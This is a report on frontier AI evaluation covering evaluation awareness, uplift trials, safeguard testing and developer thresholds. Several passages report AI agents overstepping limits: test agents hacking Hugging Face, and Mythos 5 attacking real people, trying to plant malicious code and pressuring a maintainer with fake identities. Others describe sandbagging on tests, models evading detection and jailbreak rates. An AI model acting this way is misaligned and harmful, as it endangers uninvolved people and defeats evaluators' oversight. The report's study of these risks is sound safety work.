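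Suppose evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a model has a certain dangerous ability. Their test detects the ability nine times out of ten, and a model without it never passes. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops to about 4%. Now suppose a capable model would hold back in half the cases where it would otherwise pass. A failure then lowers the chance only to about 19%, so the same result gives the evaluators much less reason to feel reassured.

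Models can pick up clues about where they are. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that an open-source agent, OpenClaw, had identified the institute by name from inside a closed test environment, despite countermeasures. The agent also inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research activity. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment. Neither finding shows that a model scored lower on a dangerous-capability test because it recognised the test.

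Researchers have only begun to measure evaluation awareness systematically. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from transcripts of real safety evaluations and of ordinary use. It measures how reliably a model can detect that it is being evaluated and how easy each evaluation is to recognise. Evaluators could use the second measure to choose tests that models are less likely to detect.

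But these measurements of awareness also depend on the method used, like the scores they are supposed to check. Li and colleagues found that 11.25% of the variation in results came from which model had produced the transcripts of ordinary use, and that this choice could change how models ranked. A prompt that measured awareness well in one model could do hardly better than guessing in another. If two institutes report different levels of awareness for the same model, the difference may come from their methods.

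Good behaviour in a test is ambiguous for the same reason. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was easy to see. It said it might become more concerned if future models showed much less misconduct, since they could have learned to avoid detection. For misuse, the main worry is that a model will refuse harmful requests more often in tests than in real use, which would make its safeguards look stronger than they are.

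### Realism against containment

A realistic cyber test gives the model what an attacker would have, including internet access. In summer 2026, this led to attacks on people not involved in the tests. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. UK AISI also had an incident in late July.

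UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted a challenge on two cyber ranges, one old and one new. The institute had left the internet open so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters to see the models' full ability. In ten of the runs, UK AISI counted a total of 19 actions by agents against real people or organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI has found no resulting harm.

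No operator had asked for these attacks, so they were a control problem that arose during a misuse evaluation. They also affected the evaluation. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going out of bounds, so a failure in those runs is weak evidence about its ability. One agent also left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The usual margin of error is valid only if runs don't influence each other, and some of these runs influenced later ones.

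UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had resumed most of its work by 1 October, after tightening control of internet access, adding real-time monitoring of runs, and reassessing how it designs tests and their environments. Companies have gone further in some respects. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models with a stored copy of web pages instead of the live internet, and says most evaluations don't need the live internet either. Anthropic has disabled live web access for its internal evaluations, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*.

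These are sensible precautions, but each can change scores for reasons unrelated to the model:

- An agent that can no longer download a tool may fail a task it would have solved in June.
- Monitoring that stops an agent when it leaves the permitted area may also end a run that would have gone on to succeed properly.
- Repaired prompts and checks that every task has a solution should raise scores.

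Suppose a model solved 40% of a set of tasks before the restrictions, and its successor solves 40% with them in place. If the restrictions made the tasks harder, the successor is more dangerous, but a chart of the two scores would show no progress.

Restricting a model's internet connection during a test prevents much of the searching for solutions online, which is one of the common forms of cheating that UK AISI found. The test then measures the model's own ability better, but it resembles a real attack less, because real attackers have internet access. An institute therefore has to give up some external validity to gain construct validity and safety.

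Evaluators can replace the real internet with a simulated one, with invented projects and people, but then they have to consider how the model interprets the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other models.

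Järviniemi and colleagues recommend against dismissing bad behaviour in a simulation on the grounds that the model knew nobody would get hurt. Their evidence supports this recommendation, because the same reasoning accompanied the attack on a real maintainer in July. A model's stated belief that a target is simulated is a poor guide to whether it would spare a real one.

Good results, such as a low attack rate, are harder to interpret. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when Anthropic replayed the July run from a particular point in the transcript, Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. UK AISI and Anthropic both studied the incident closely, with access to the same model, and agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. But they disagree about whether newer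 models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

### Testing a model or a whole system

The tests discussed so far are of models, and the Network's members had left how to test whole systems as an open question. Singapore AISI addressed that question in a July 2026 post. It recommends that evaluators reach the system the way its users do, with the same filters, tools and stored history, and isolate it so that the test can't affect live services. Strong results on a standard benchmark don't show that a system is fit for use, because the model may fail once a company has connected it to the company's data and rules.

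UK AISI ran its July exercise with the developers' filters off. Companies don't sell the models that way, so the exercise shows what the models can do rather than what a customer could get from them. A test of the whole system could show what a customer could get, but it goes out of date faster. A company can add a tool or change a filter without touching the model, and either change may alter the result. Even a test of the model alone has this problem to some extent. The two versions of Mythos Preview had the same name, but the later one performed noticeably better on the cyber ranges.

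Singapore AISI suggests two ways to judge a system when no common standard exists. Evaluators can name failures that are unacceptable whatever the overall score, and retest until they no longer occur. They can also compare the system with its own earlier version, a similar product or a person doing the same job. Comparing it with an earlier version works well for misuse because it shows whether an update made harmful help easier to get. It doesn't help two governments compare different products, and Singapore AISI says evaluators still lack reporting standards for this.

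Another gap between tests and real use is reliability. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models and finds that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only marginally. The same agent often succeeded at a task on one run and failed on the next under identical conditions. The Princeton researchers were mainly thinking of businesses that use agents, but unreliability also limits attackers who can't keep trying until something works. An average score overstates how much an agent helps an attacker who has a single chance before the defenders notice, if the agent's rare failures are the kind that give the attack away.

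### Linking old tests to new ones

Agreeing on tests can still be worthwhile for countries even if the tests stop being valid this quickly, because evaluators can replace a test and keep results comparable if they link the new test to the old one. Examination boards, which set new questions every year, do this by repeating some questions or giving both papers to the same candidates.

AI evaluators can compare scores from an old test and a new one by running the same models on both. Suppose three models score 20, 40 and 60 on the old test and 10, 30 and 50 on the new one. The new test is about 10 points harder, so a fourth model that scores 65 on it would probably have scored about 75 on the old one. Evaluators can use the same method when only the conditions change. For example, UK AISI could rerun several older models under its new internet restrictions and see how far their scores move.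 Its July exercise already had a suitable design, since it ran the same seven models on an existing range and a new one.

Scores on an old test can be linked to scores on its replacement only if both tests are in use at the same time. A perfect score on the old test gives little information about how the two scales correspond, because the model might have scored far higher if the test had contained harder tasks. Evaluators therefore have to introduce the replacement while the best models still get different scores on the old test. On UK AISI's hacking exercises, models reached near-perfect scores only about three months after the first clear sign of faster progress.

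Linking also requires the two tests to measure roughly the same ability. If UK AISI adds active defences to a range, a model has to avoid detection as well as break in, and it may be good at one but poor at the other. No fixed number of points can then convert scores on the old range into scores on the new one. Linking also cannot correct for cheating or evaluation awareness if these affect the two tests differently.

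Finally, evaluators need access to the same models. In a letter published in September 2026, UK AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. A British minister has since confirmed that the institute is testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name them all. As long as a model is available in only one country, institutes elsewhere can't use it to link their tests.

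Open models avoid this problem, because every institute can download the same version and keep it for years. They would make good common reference points for the Network, whose members used open models in all three joint exercises. But they trail the best closed models by several months, so institutes that base a link on them have to extrapolate to the newest and most capable systems.

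## Uplift: how much a model adds to what a person could already do

A valid test shows what a model can do by itself, but an attacker's success also depends on whether the attacker can make use of the model's help. Uplift studies measure this directly, by comparing people who have the model with similar people who have only a stated set of other tools (the baseline). If P₁ is the success rate with the model and P₀ the success rate at the baseline, they can express uplift in two ways:

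Uplift as a difference = P₁ − P₀

Uplift as a ratio = P₁ ÷ P₀

The ratio of success rates with and without a model can rank tasks differently from the difference between those rates. If a model raises success from 2% to 6% on one task and from 40% to 60% on another, the ratio is larger for the first task (3 against 1.5), but the difference is larger for the second (20 percentage points against 4). If 1,000 people attempted each task, the model would add 40 successes on the first and 200 on the second.

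In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) prefer the ratio because it allows comparisons between tasks with different units. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite, and they would treat this as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. In a small study, the lack of unaided successes could also be luck. If 5% of people can do a task unaided, a baseline group of 20 has about a 36% chance of including none of them (0.95²⁰).

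*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies improvement, which studies do not always find. People can do worse with a model, for instance if they trust its mistakes.

### How the baseline changes the answer

Suppose 40% of beginners complete a task with a new model. The uplift depends on what the researchers compare this with:

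| Baseline (invented figures) | Success at baseline | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet search without AI | 10% | 30 points | 4.0 |
| The developer's previous model | 25% | 15 points | 1.6 |
| The best open model | 32% | 8 points | 1.25 |

All three answers are correct. The first shows how much AI has changed what beginners can do, and the third shows how much this model adds to what they could download for free.

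The marginal risk from a model depends on this uplift, how many people would try, and how much harm each success would do. It therefore changes whenever the freely available tools improve. If the best open model reaches 38% a year later, the uplift from the new model falls from 8 points to 2, even though the model hasn't changed and beginners are more dangerous than before.

Comparing a new model with existing ones is reasonable when deciding on one release, because withholding a model prevents little if attackers can get nearly the same help elsewhere. But it can hide a large change that happens in small steps. If six models in a row each add 5 percentage points, success rises from 10% to 40%, yet each developer that compares its model with the previous one finds an uplift of only 5 points. A researcher interviewed for *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) called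 this a "boiling frog" problem.

Real results also depend on which model is used for comparison. In spring 2026, Anthropic ran a trial in which people planned virology work with Claude Mythos Preview. According to *RSP Evaluations*, an unofficial summary of the company's report, their plans had 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for people who used Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for people who used the older Opus 4.5. The improvement is 2.3 failures over Opus 4.6 but only 1.3 over Opus 4.5. People using Opus 4.5 also did better than those using its successor, which suggests that chance or differences between participants affected the averages.

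The "internet search" baseline is also getting harder to reproduce. Search engines now show AI-written answers above their results, so researchers have to block these to create a group without AI. Such a group is still a useful fixed point of comparison, but fewer and fewer people work without AI.

### The trial of beginners in a laboratory

The best public evidence on how much AI models help beginners in biology comes from a randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest and longest of its kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 access to AI models and the internet and 76 access to the internet only. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran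 without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use such models.

The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions, over eight weeks in summer 2025, to complete five laboratory tasks without human guidance. The three core tasks together modelled building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant belonged to. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, helped fund the study, but funders had no authority over its design.

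Only nine of the 153 people completed the core sequence, four of those with the models (5.2%) and five of those without (6.6%). The difference is −1.4 percentage points and the ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So the result is compatible with the models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Two more successes in the group with models would have given it the higher success rate.

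The researchers planned the trial expecting about 19% of people to succeed without the models and 40% with them, far more than actually did. They calculate that, at the actual success rate without the models, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The trial makes a very large effect unlikely. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −9 to +6 percentage points, though the usual formula used to calculate it is rough with so few successes. That interval excludes the 21-point gain the researchers had planned for, but not a gain of 5 points, which would be serious if thousands of people made the attempt.

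The other results were more favourable to the models. Participants with the models did better on four of the five tasks. On the cell-growing task, 69% succeeded with the models and 55% without, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. Those with the models also finished that task about six days earlier. Participants with the models had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

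Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model that they had not planned in advance. They estimate that AI access multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. By this estimate, there is an 86% probability that AI access helps at least a little, and effects above about 2.6 times are unlikely. This figure is more informative but weaker as evidence, because researchers who choose an analysis after seeing the data have more freedom to find an effect.

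Several observations suggest why the models helped so little. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Four in ten participants with access to the models never showed one a photograph of their work, and people who used the models more did no better on the cell task. During the trial, participants with access came to see the models as less useful, while those without access became more convinced that a model would have helped.

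The trial can't show what a trained team could do, or what beginners could do with more practice using AI. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the separate tasks into one project. This made the work easier than a real attempt, but the eight-week limit and short training may have made it harder. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

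### From uplift to risk

Even a precise measure of uplift would not be enough to determine how much more likely an attack is. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, tried to connect uplift to the likelihood of an attack by surveying 77 people: biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with a strong record. Before the trial's results came out, the median respondent expected 12% of participants to succeed without the models and 27% with them. The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%.

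The respondents also estimated the chance of a very large disease outbreak caused by people in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3%, which fell to 0.2% after they learned the trial's results. If a future trial found a success rate of 25% with models and 5% without, they would put the chance at 0.7%. A fivefold uplift would about double their initial estimate, presumably because the chance of an outbreak depends mostly on things other than a beginner's laboratory skill. These estimates are opinions, and they cover accidental releases as well as attacks, but they give governments a rough idea of how much a given uplift should worry them, which the trial alone can't.

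### Eight months between the first session and the results

Hong and colleagues began the laboratory sessions on 26 June 2025 and published on 18 February 2026, almost eight months later. If capability doubles about every four months, as UK AISI estimates for software tasks, models would have become about four times as capable in that time. Companies released four leading models while the trial was running, according to one of its senior authors, writing for METR. Preparation took even longer, since the project needed four people working full-time for over a year.

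The fourfold figure doesn't apply to laboratory work. The software measure is the length of task a model can complete alone, whereas the trial measured the share of people who finished a fixed set of tasks. A model that can handle programming tasks four times as long might raise that share a lot or not at all. A software agent can also run its program and see within seconds whether it works, while a beginner in a laboratory may not discover a manual mistake for days.

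Knowledge was probably not the main obstacle in the trial. OpenAI's o3, one of the models available to participants, had already outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. If beginners fail because they can't see what is going wrong, a more knowledgeable model will not help much, but one that can watch them work and correct them might help a great deal. Uplift could then increase suddenly.

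The forecasters expect slow change. In their second survey, they predicted that 7% of participants with models would complete the core sequence in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Developers are more cautious. In June 2026, Anthropic classified Claude Mythos 5 as having capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons. According to MCNAIR's outside review of a later model, Anthropic treats several of its models as able to give significant help with such weapons to people with only a basic technical background. The Hong trial does not settle whether that judgment is right, because it tested models about a year older.

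### Why other studies found more uplift

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied beginners who worked on biology problems at a computer for up to 13 hours. Those with AI models were "4.16× more accurate" than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, the beginners with AI scored higher than the experts, who had no AI.

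The 4.16 figure is an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure in each group. Accuracy rose about 12 percentage points, from about 5% to just over 17%, or to about 3.4 times the starting rate. The 4.16 is therefore not directly comparable with the 1.42 from the laboratory trial, and the gap between them narrows when both are expressed as ratios of success rates.

Most of the gap remains, and neither the models nor the baseline can explain it, because both studies used leading models from mid-2025, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, and compared them with the internet without AI. The main difference is the task. A person can copy a model's answer into a form, but has to carry out laboratory work by hand. Zhang and colleagues found that the models often scored higher alone than the beginners who used them, so on many questions the person added nothing. The participants also differed, since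 some in the computer study had experience in testing AI models and writing prompts. That study is a weak guide to beginners in general, because it had only 57 participants and ten of them did most of the question sets.

One result from the same study shows how the baseline can affect measured uplift. For a long virology problem, the researchers gave both groups the key scientific paper, and the advantage of using AI disappeared. Participants scored 0.58 without AI and 0.53 with it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models would otherwise have helped by finding the right source, which both groups already had. This explanation is plausible but not certain, because models refused some requests in this test and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

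UK AISI also reported a large effect in 2025. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts with a model were almost five times more likely to write a feasible laboratory plan for recreating a virus than those with only the internet. That could be a rise from 2% to 10% or from 15% to 75%, which would have very different implications for security. The result fits those above, because writing a plan is closer to answering questions than to carrying the plan out. The institute added that beginners can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have a model, but this alone doesn't show how much the model helped, since some beginners in the Hong trial succeeded at hard tasks without one.

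| Study | Participants | Task | Baseline | Result with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 beginners | Eight weeks of laboratory work | Internet without AI | No clear change in completing the sequence; about 1.4 times per task, uncertain |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 beginners | Biology problems at a computer | Internet without AI | Accuracy up from about 5% to 17% |
| UK AISI, according to Transformer | Non-experts | Writing a laboratory plan | Internet | Almost five times as likely to be feasible |
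| Anthropic, according to *RSP Evaluations* | Users of three Claude models | Planning virology work | Earlier Claude models | 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 and 5.6 |

In cybersecurity, UK AISI commissioned a randomised trial almost the same size as Hong's. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes the trial, in which 157 people attempted security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. The participants represent attackers below expert level, so the trial can't measure how much models help a team as skilled as GTG-1002, the espionage group that used Claude.

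### Proposals for a standard uplift study

The Network left uplift studies out of its July 2026 guidance, but researchers have already proposed much of what a standard would contain. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025; GPAI means general-purpose AI) lists good practices for each stage of a study, from design to documentation. It is partly meant for companies that must evaluate their models under the EU's AI law. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, contains preliminary advice on uplift studies but does not yet cover everything researchers may need to report about them.

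Paskov and colleagues collected the most detailed proposals by interviewing 16 people who had run such studies, seven of which concerned misuse. Their main suggestions are:

- shared libraries of tasks, so that each team doesn't have to invent its own
- conventions for baselines, including standard sets of tools for the group without the model
- fixed versions of models that developers keep available for the whole study
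- measuring how skilled participants are at using AI, and taking this into account
- keeping the group without AI from using it, for example with restricted laptops

Conventions for baselines would probably do the most to help countries agree, and require the least effort. Institutes could keep one fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI, to show the total change over the years, and add a second, the best open model available at the time, to show what a new release contributes. If they also published every group's success rate instead of only the ratio, another government could calculate uplift against whichever baseline it preferred.

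Shared tasks are harder to agree on. Paskov and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may settle on tasks that are easy to measure rather than ones that matter. A single task also covers only one route to harm, so finding no uplift on that route gives little evidence about the others.

One researcher found that a model had begun to refuse requests it used to accept, apparently because the developer had updated it. Using a fixed version would prevent this but would be less realistic, because real attackers switch to better models when they appear. Hong and colleagues instead gave participants the new models that came out during the trial, so their result describes a changing set of models.

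The most obvious objection to a standard study is its cost. The Hong trial cost $1.9 million, according to the METR post, which compares this with estimates of $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks. The comparison somewhat understates the relative expense of trials, because anyone can rerun a benchmark on a new model for little money, whereas a new trial needs new participants.

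Governments can't agree on a standard trial size until they agree on how much uplift is dangerous, because detecting a smaller uplift takes more people. Vaccaro and colleagues want studies to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, and give a fivefold increase as an example. With a baseline of 6.6%, the standard formula gives about 50 people per group for a fivefold increase, so the Hong trial was large enough to detect one. A 95% chance of detecting a doubling would take more than 500 per group.

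Some researchers doubt that large trials are the right aim. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports on a small pilot, recommends rich descriptions of how people use a model over formal statistical tests, on the grounds that regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. Descriptions explained a good deal in the Hong trial, such as why participants gave up on the models. But a government deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards faces something close to a yes-or-no question, and ten people's experiences can't show whether a model doubles the success rate.

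The ethical objections are harder to resolve with more funding. Researchers can't recruit real attackers or ask volunteers to build weapons, so they substitute other participants and tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking that performance on a substitute task predicts performance on similar tasks, and suggest that it should explain more than a quarter of the variation. That is a low bar, and nobody can check whether the substitute predicts performance on the real task. Studies of experts raise more serious problems, because a team using a model for new and difficult research might discover something dangerous. The METR post argues that researchers should start piloting such studies now, with more oversight than studies of beginners need.

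To address the speed problem, the same post proposes running a trial about every six months, independently of model releases. Developers would still use quick benchmarks for each release, and the trials would show how far to trust those benchmarks. This works only if a company can still tighten a model's safeguards after release, so it fails for open models, because nobody can recall copies already downloaded.

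Vaccaro and colleagues go further and propose predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to earlier trials. Researchers would then need new trials only for spot checks and to follow up worrying predictions. But fitting such a formula takes many comparable trials, and the few that exist differ in task, participants and baseline. The laboratory trial also gives a reason not to rely on benchmarks, because models that outscored most virologists on written questions made no clear difference to whether beginners finished the work.

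## Safeguards and thresholds: from a test result to a decision

Capability tests and uplift studies are often run with a model's filters switched off, so they measure how much the model could add to an attack if no safeguards got in the way. After release, the risk also depends on how well the safeguards work. Two governments can therefore agree on a model's score and still disagree about whether it is safe to release.

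OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. But it also says that the Astra results it shows come from a version for approved security work, not the version for ordinary customers, which has tighter safeguards. To judge the risk, an evaluator needs to know which version an attacker could reach and how often its safeguards fail.

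A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, about a fifth of the earlier level.

Evaluators can still disagree widely about the risk. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915¹⁰). If the company closed the account after three attempts, the chance would be about 23%. An evaluator who looks only at refusals will therefore estimate a higher risk than one who also considers account monitoring. Neither figure is a forecast, because real attackers' requests don't come from OpenAI's test set.

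### How evaluators test safeguards

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published before the institute changed its name in February 2025, recommends five steps to developers. The first is to state what their safeguards must achieve. For example, a company whose terms of use ban malicious cyberattacks can require its safeguards to prevent them. It should also say which attackers the safeguards are meant to stop.

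Next, the developer lists its safeguards. System safeguards, such as refusals and filters, stop people who already have access from getting harmful help. Access safeguards stop attackers from getting access, and maintenance safeguards keep the others working over time. The principles don't cover protection against theft of the model.

The developer then gathers evidence that the safeguards work, for example from red-teaming, fixed sets of harmful requests, or automated attacks. Outsiders should either gather some of this evidence or check it. Finally, the developer plans regular reassessments and decides whether the evidence and the plan together are good enough. The institute wants developers to write down the reasons for this decision, show them to outsiders who can criticise them, and possibly publish a redacted version.

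Naming the attacker may be the most useful part. A filter that stops a casual user for an evening may fail against a skilled team within a month, and a company that didn't have to name the attacker could truthfully call it effective. But the principles have no pass mark. One company could accept a safeguard that its red team beat after 20 hours, while another rejected one that lasted 200 hours, and both would have followed all five steps. The Network's guidance on benchmarks also leaves room for two parties to agree on the process and disagree about the result.

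OpenAI says it is working with other companies on a common system for rating jailbreaks. If they succeed, evaluators could agree on how serious a particular weakness is, but they would still have to decide how serious a weakness must be to delay a release.

### Why safeguard results go out of date

If a model genuinely solves a task, that version will still have the ability next year. A red team's failure to get past a filter is less lasting evidence, because it covers only the attacks the team knew about and had time to try. Somebody may find a new jailbreak a week later, even if the model and the filter haven't changed. The AI Security Institute gives new jailbreaks as the main example of why developers should keep reassessing their safeguards.

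Far more people can also try to jailbreak a model once it is released. Ten testers working full-time for two weeks put in about 800 hours. If a model has a million daily users and one in 10,000 of them spends an hour a day looking for a jailbreak, those users will match that total in eight days. They are probably less skilled than the testers, but only one of them has to succeed, and that person can share the jailbreak with people who could not have found it themselves.

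Developers also change the safeguards. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to interfere with legitimate work more than it would like at launch, and plans to adjust them. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that they may interrupt tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Customers dislike such interruptions, so a company has a commercial reason to loosen its safeguards after outside testers have finished.

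Deciding how strict a filter should be involves a trade-off that test results alone can't settle. Suppose a service gets a million requests a day, 100 of them malicious. A strict filter stops 99 of the malicious requests, but also stops 1% of the harmless ones, or about 10,000. A looser filter stops 90 malicious requests and about 1,000 harmless ones. Evaluators could measure all of these numbers accurately and still disagree about whether about 9,000 fewer interruptions are worth nine more harmful answers a day.

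OpenAI tries to keep its results current by rerunning old jailbreaks to check that the safeguards still block them, and by looking for new jailbreaks. It also has a team on call around the clock. Outside institutes have less control over whether their results stay current. If British and Japanese testers examine the same model three weeks apart, they may reach different conclusions even if neither made a mistake. A safeguard result is hard to interpret unless the report gives the date, the exact configuration, and how long the testers spent trying to bypass the safeguards.

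### Where developers draw their lines

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into levels and connects the company's tests to decisions about development and release. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the next level, Critical. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra was its first model to reach that level.

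A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and develop working attacks on them without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, when given only a general goal.

The perfect score on ExploitBench was weak evidence for this, because the test uses known flaws and OpenAI was worried the model might have seen the answers in training. The company built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol while using far fewer tokens, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate assessment led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in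 a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks on both.

Testers can measure whether an attack works, since the code either gives the attacker control or it doesn't. But OpenAI had to judge whether success against a browser and an operating system showed that Astra could attack "many" critical systems. This inference seems reasonable, because browsers and operating systems are among the most heavily defended software in ordinary use. Another company could have looked at the same results and asked for tests on, say, banking or hospital systems before deciding.

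OpenAI also concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for Astra's release. This is a different kind of judgement, because more testing can't show how much remaining risk is acceptable. The announcement doesn't say what refusal rate would have been too low.

The August announcement shows how the burden of proof can affect the decision. Suppose two companies use the same threshold and both estimate from the evidence a 30% chance that a model has crossed it. A company that acts whenever it can't rule this out will tighten its controls, while one that waits for proof will not. They disagree about whether it is worse to tighten controls unnecessarily or to fail to tighten them when needed.

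Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons distinguish known weapons (CB-1) from novel ones (CB-2). Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 stayed below CB-2, even though the company thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

A model might save a trained team months of work without enabling it to make anything new. Evaluators can measure part of the model's effect, for example by counting the serious mistakes in plans that specialists write with and without it. But they can't safely test whether a team could make a novel weapon, so Anthropic has to infer this from harmless substitutes and expert opinion. Someone concerned mainly with the number of possible victims might also object to a threshold based on novelty, since known weapons can kill a great many people.

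| Threshold | What tests can measure | What the developer has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical for cybersecurity | Whether attacks work on the systems tested, and how much human help the model needed | Whether those systems stand for "many" others; whether the safeguards leave an acceptable risk |
| Anthropic, CB-1 (known weapons) | How much better people do on harmless substitute tasks | Whether the help is large enough to matter in a real attempt; which safeguards are enough |
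| Anthropic, CB-2 (novel weapons) | How well the model does on hard but harmless research problems | Whether this ability would extend to a new weapon; how sure to be before acting |

These levels don't fit on a single scale because "Critical" at OpenAI and "CB-2 not crossed" at Anthropic concern different harms. OpenAI's cyber threshold also depends on what a model can do on its own, while Anthropic's CB thresholds depend on which weapons people could make with a model's help. A government that wanted one rule for both companies would have to write its own.

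### What the law requires

The EU has gone furthest in writing evaluation requirements into its rules. Its AI Act places duties on providers of the most advanced models, which can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice or by other means. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in July 2025 that the code's safety and security chapter might shape what people expect of developers worldwide.

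Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the chapter's text. Evaluations must have three qualities, which Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) had proposed for the EU before the final code appeared:

- Internal validity means that a result is as accurate as possible within the test. A company can show this with large enough samples, repeated runs, careful reading of transcripts, and precautions against test questions leaking into the training data.
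- External validity means that a result holds outside the test. A company can show this by documenting how the test differs from real conditions.
- Reproducibility means that others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. One way to show this is to give the AI Office enough material to repeat the work.

The reproducibility requirement addresses a problem the American, British and Singaporean institutes had when they tested models on school arithmetic, where differences in software changed the score. The external validity requirement is easier to satisfy on paper, because documenting that a practice network lacks defences doesn't show how the model would perform against a network that has them.

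The code also requires evaluators to put at least as much effort into elicitation as the attackers in the company's own risk scenarios could. They need enough time, and the code gives 20 business days as appropriate for most cases. Companies must also test their safeguards against determined attempts to defeat them, and consider how likely the safeguards are to become less effective. Independent evaluators must take part unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe, or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. A company that finds none must allow for the additional uncertainty.

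The code, however, leaves the main decision on thresholds to the company. The company must define levels of risk in terms of what the model can do, make them measurable, and include at least one level that its model hasn't reached. It must then explain why staying within its limits keeps the risk acceptable, and add a safety margin for errors such as too little elicitation. If the risk is not acceptable, the company is not allowed to go ahead. Two companies could follow these rules, set different limits, and make opposite decisions about equally dangerous models.

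One provision comes closer to a common standard of acceptable risk. A company may use an existing model as a safe reference if the model was on the market before the code appeared in July 2025, the company knows enough about it, and nobody has reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The company can then skip much of the testing for a new model that is no more capable or dangerous. In effect, the EU has provisionally accepted the risk from models that were already on the market, as a practical choice and without experimental evidence that this was the right level of risk.

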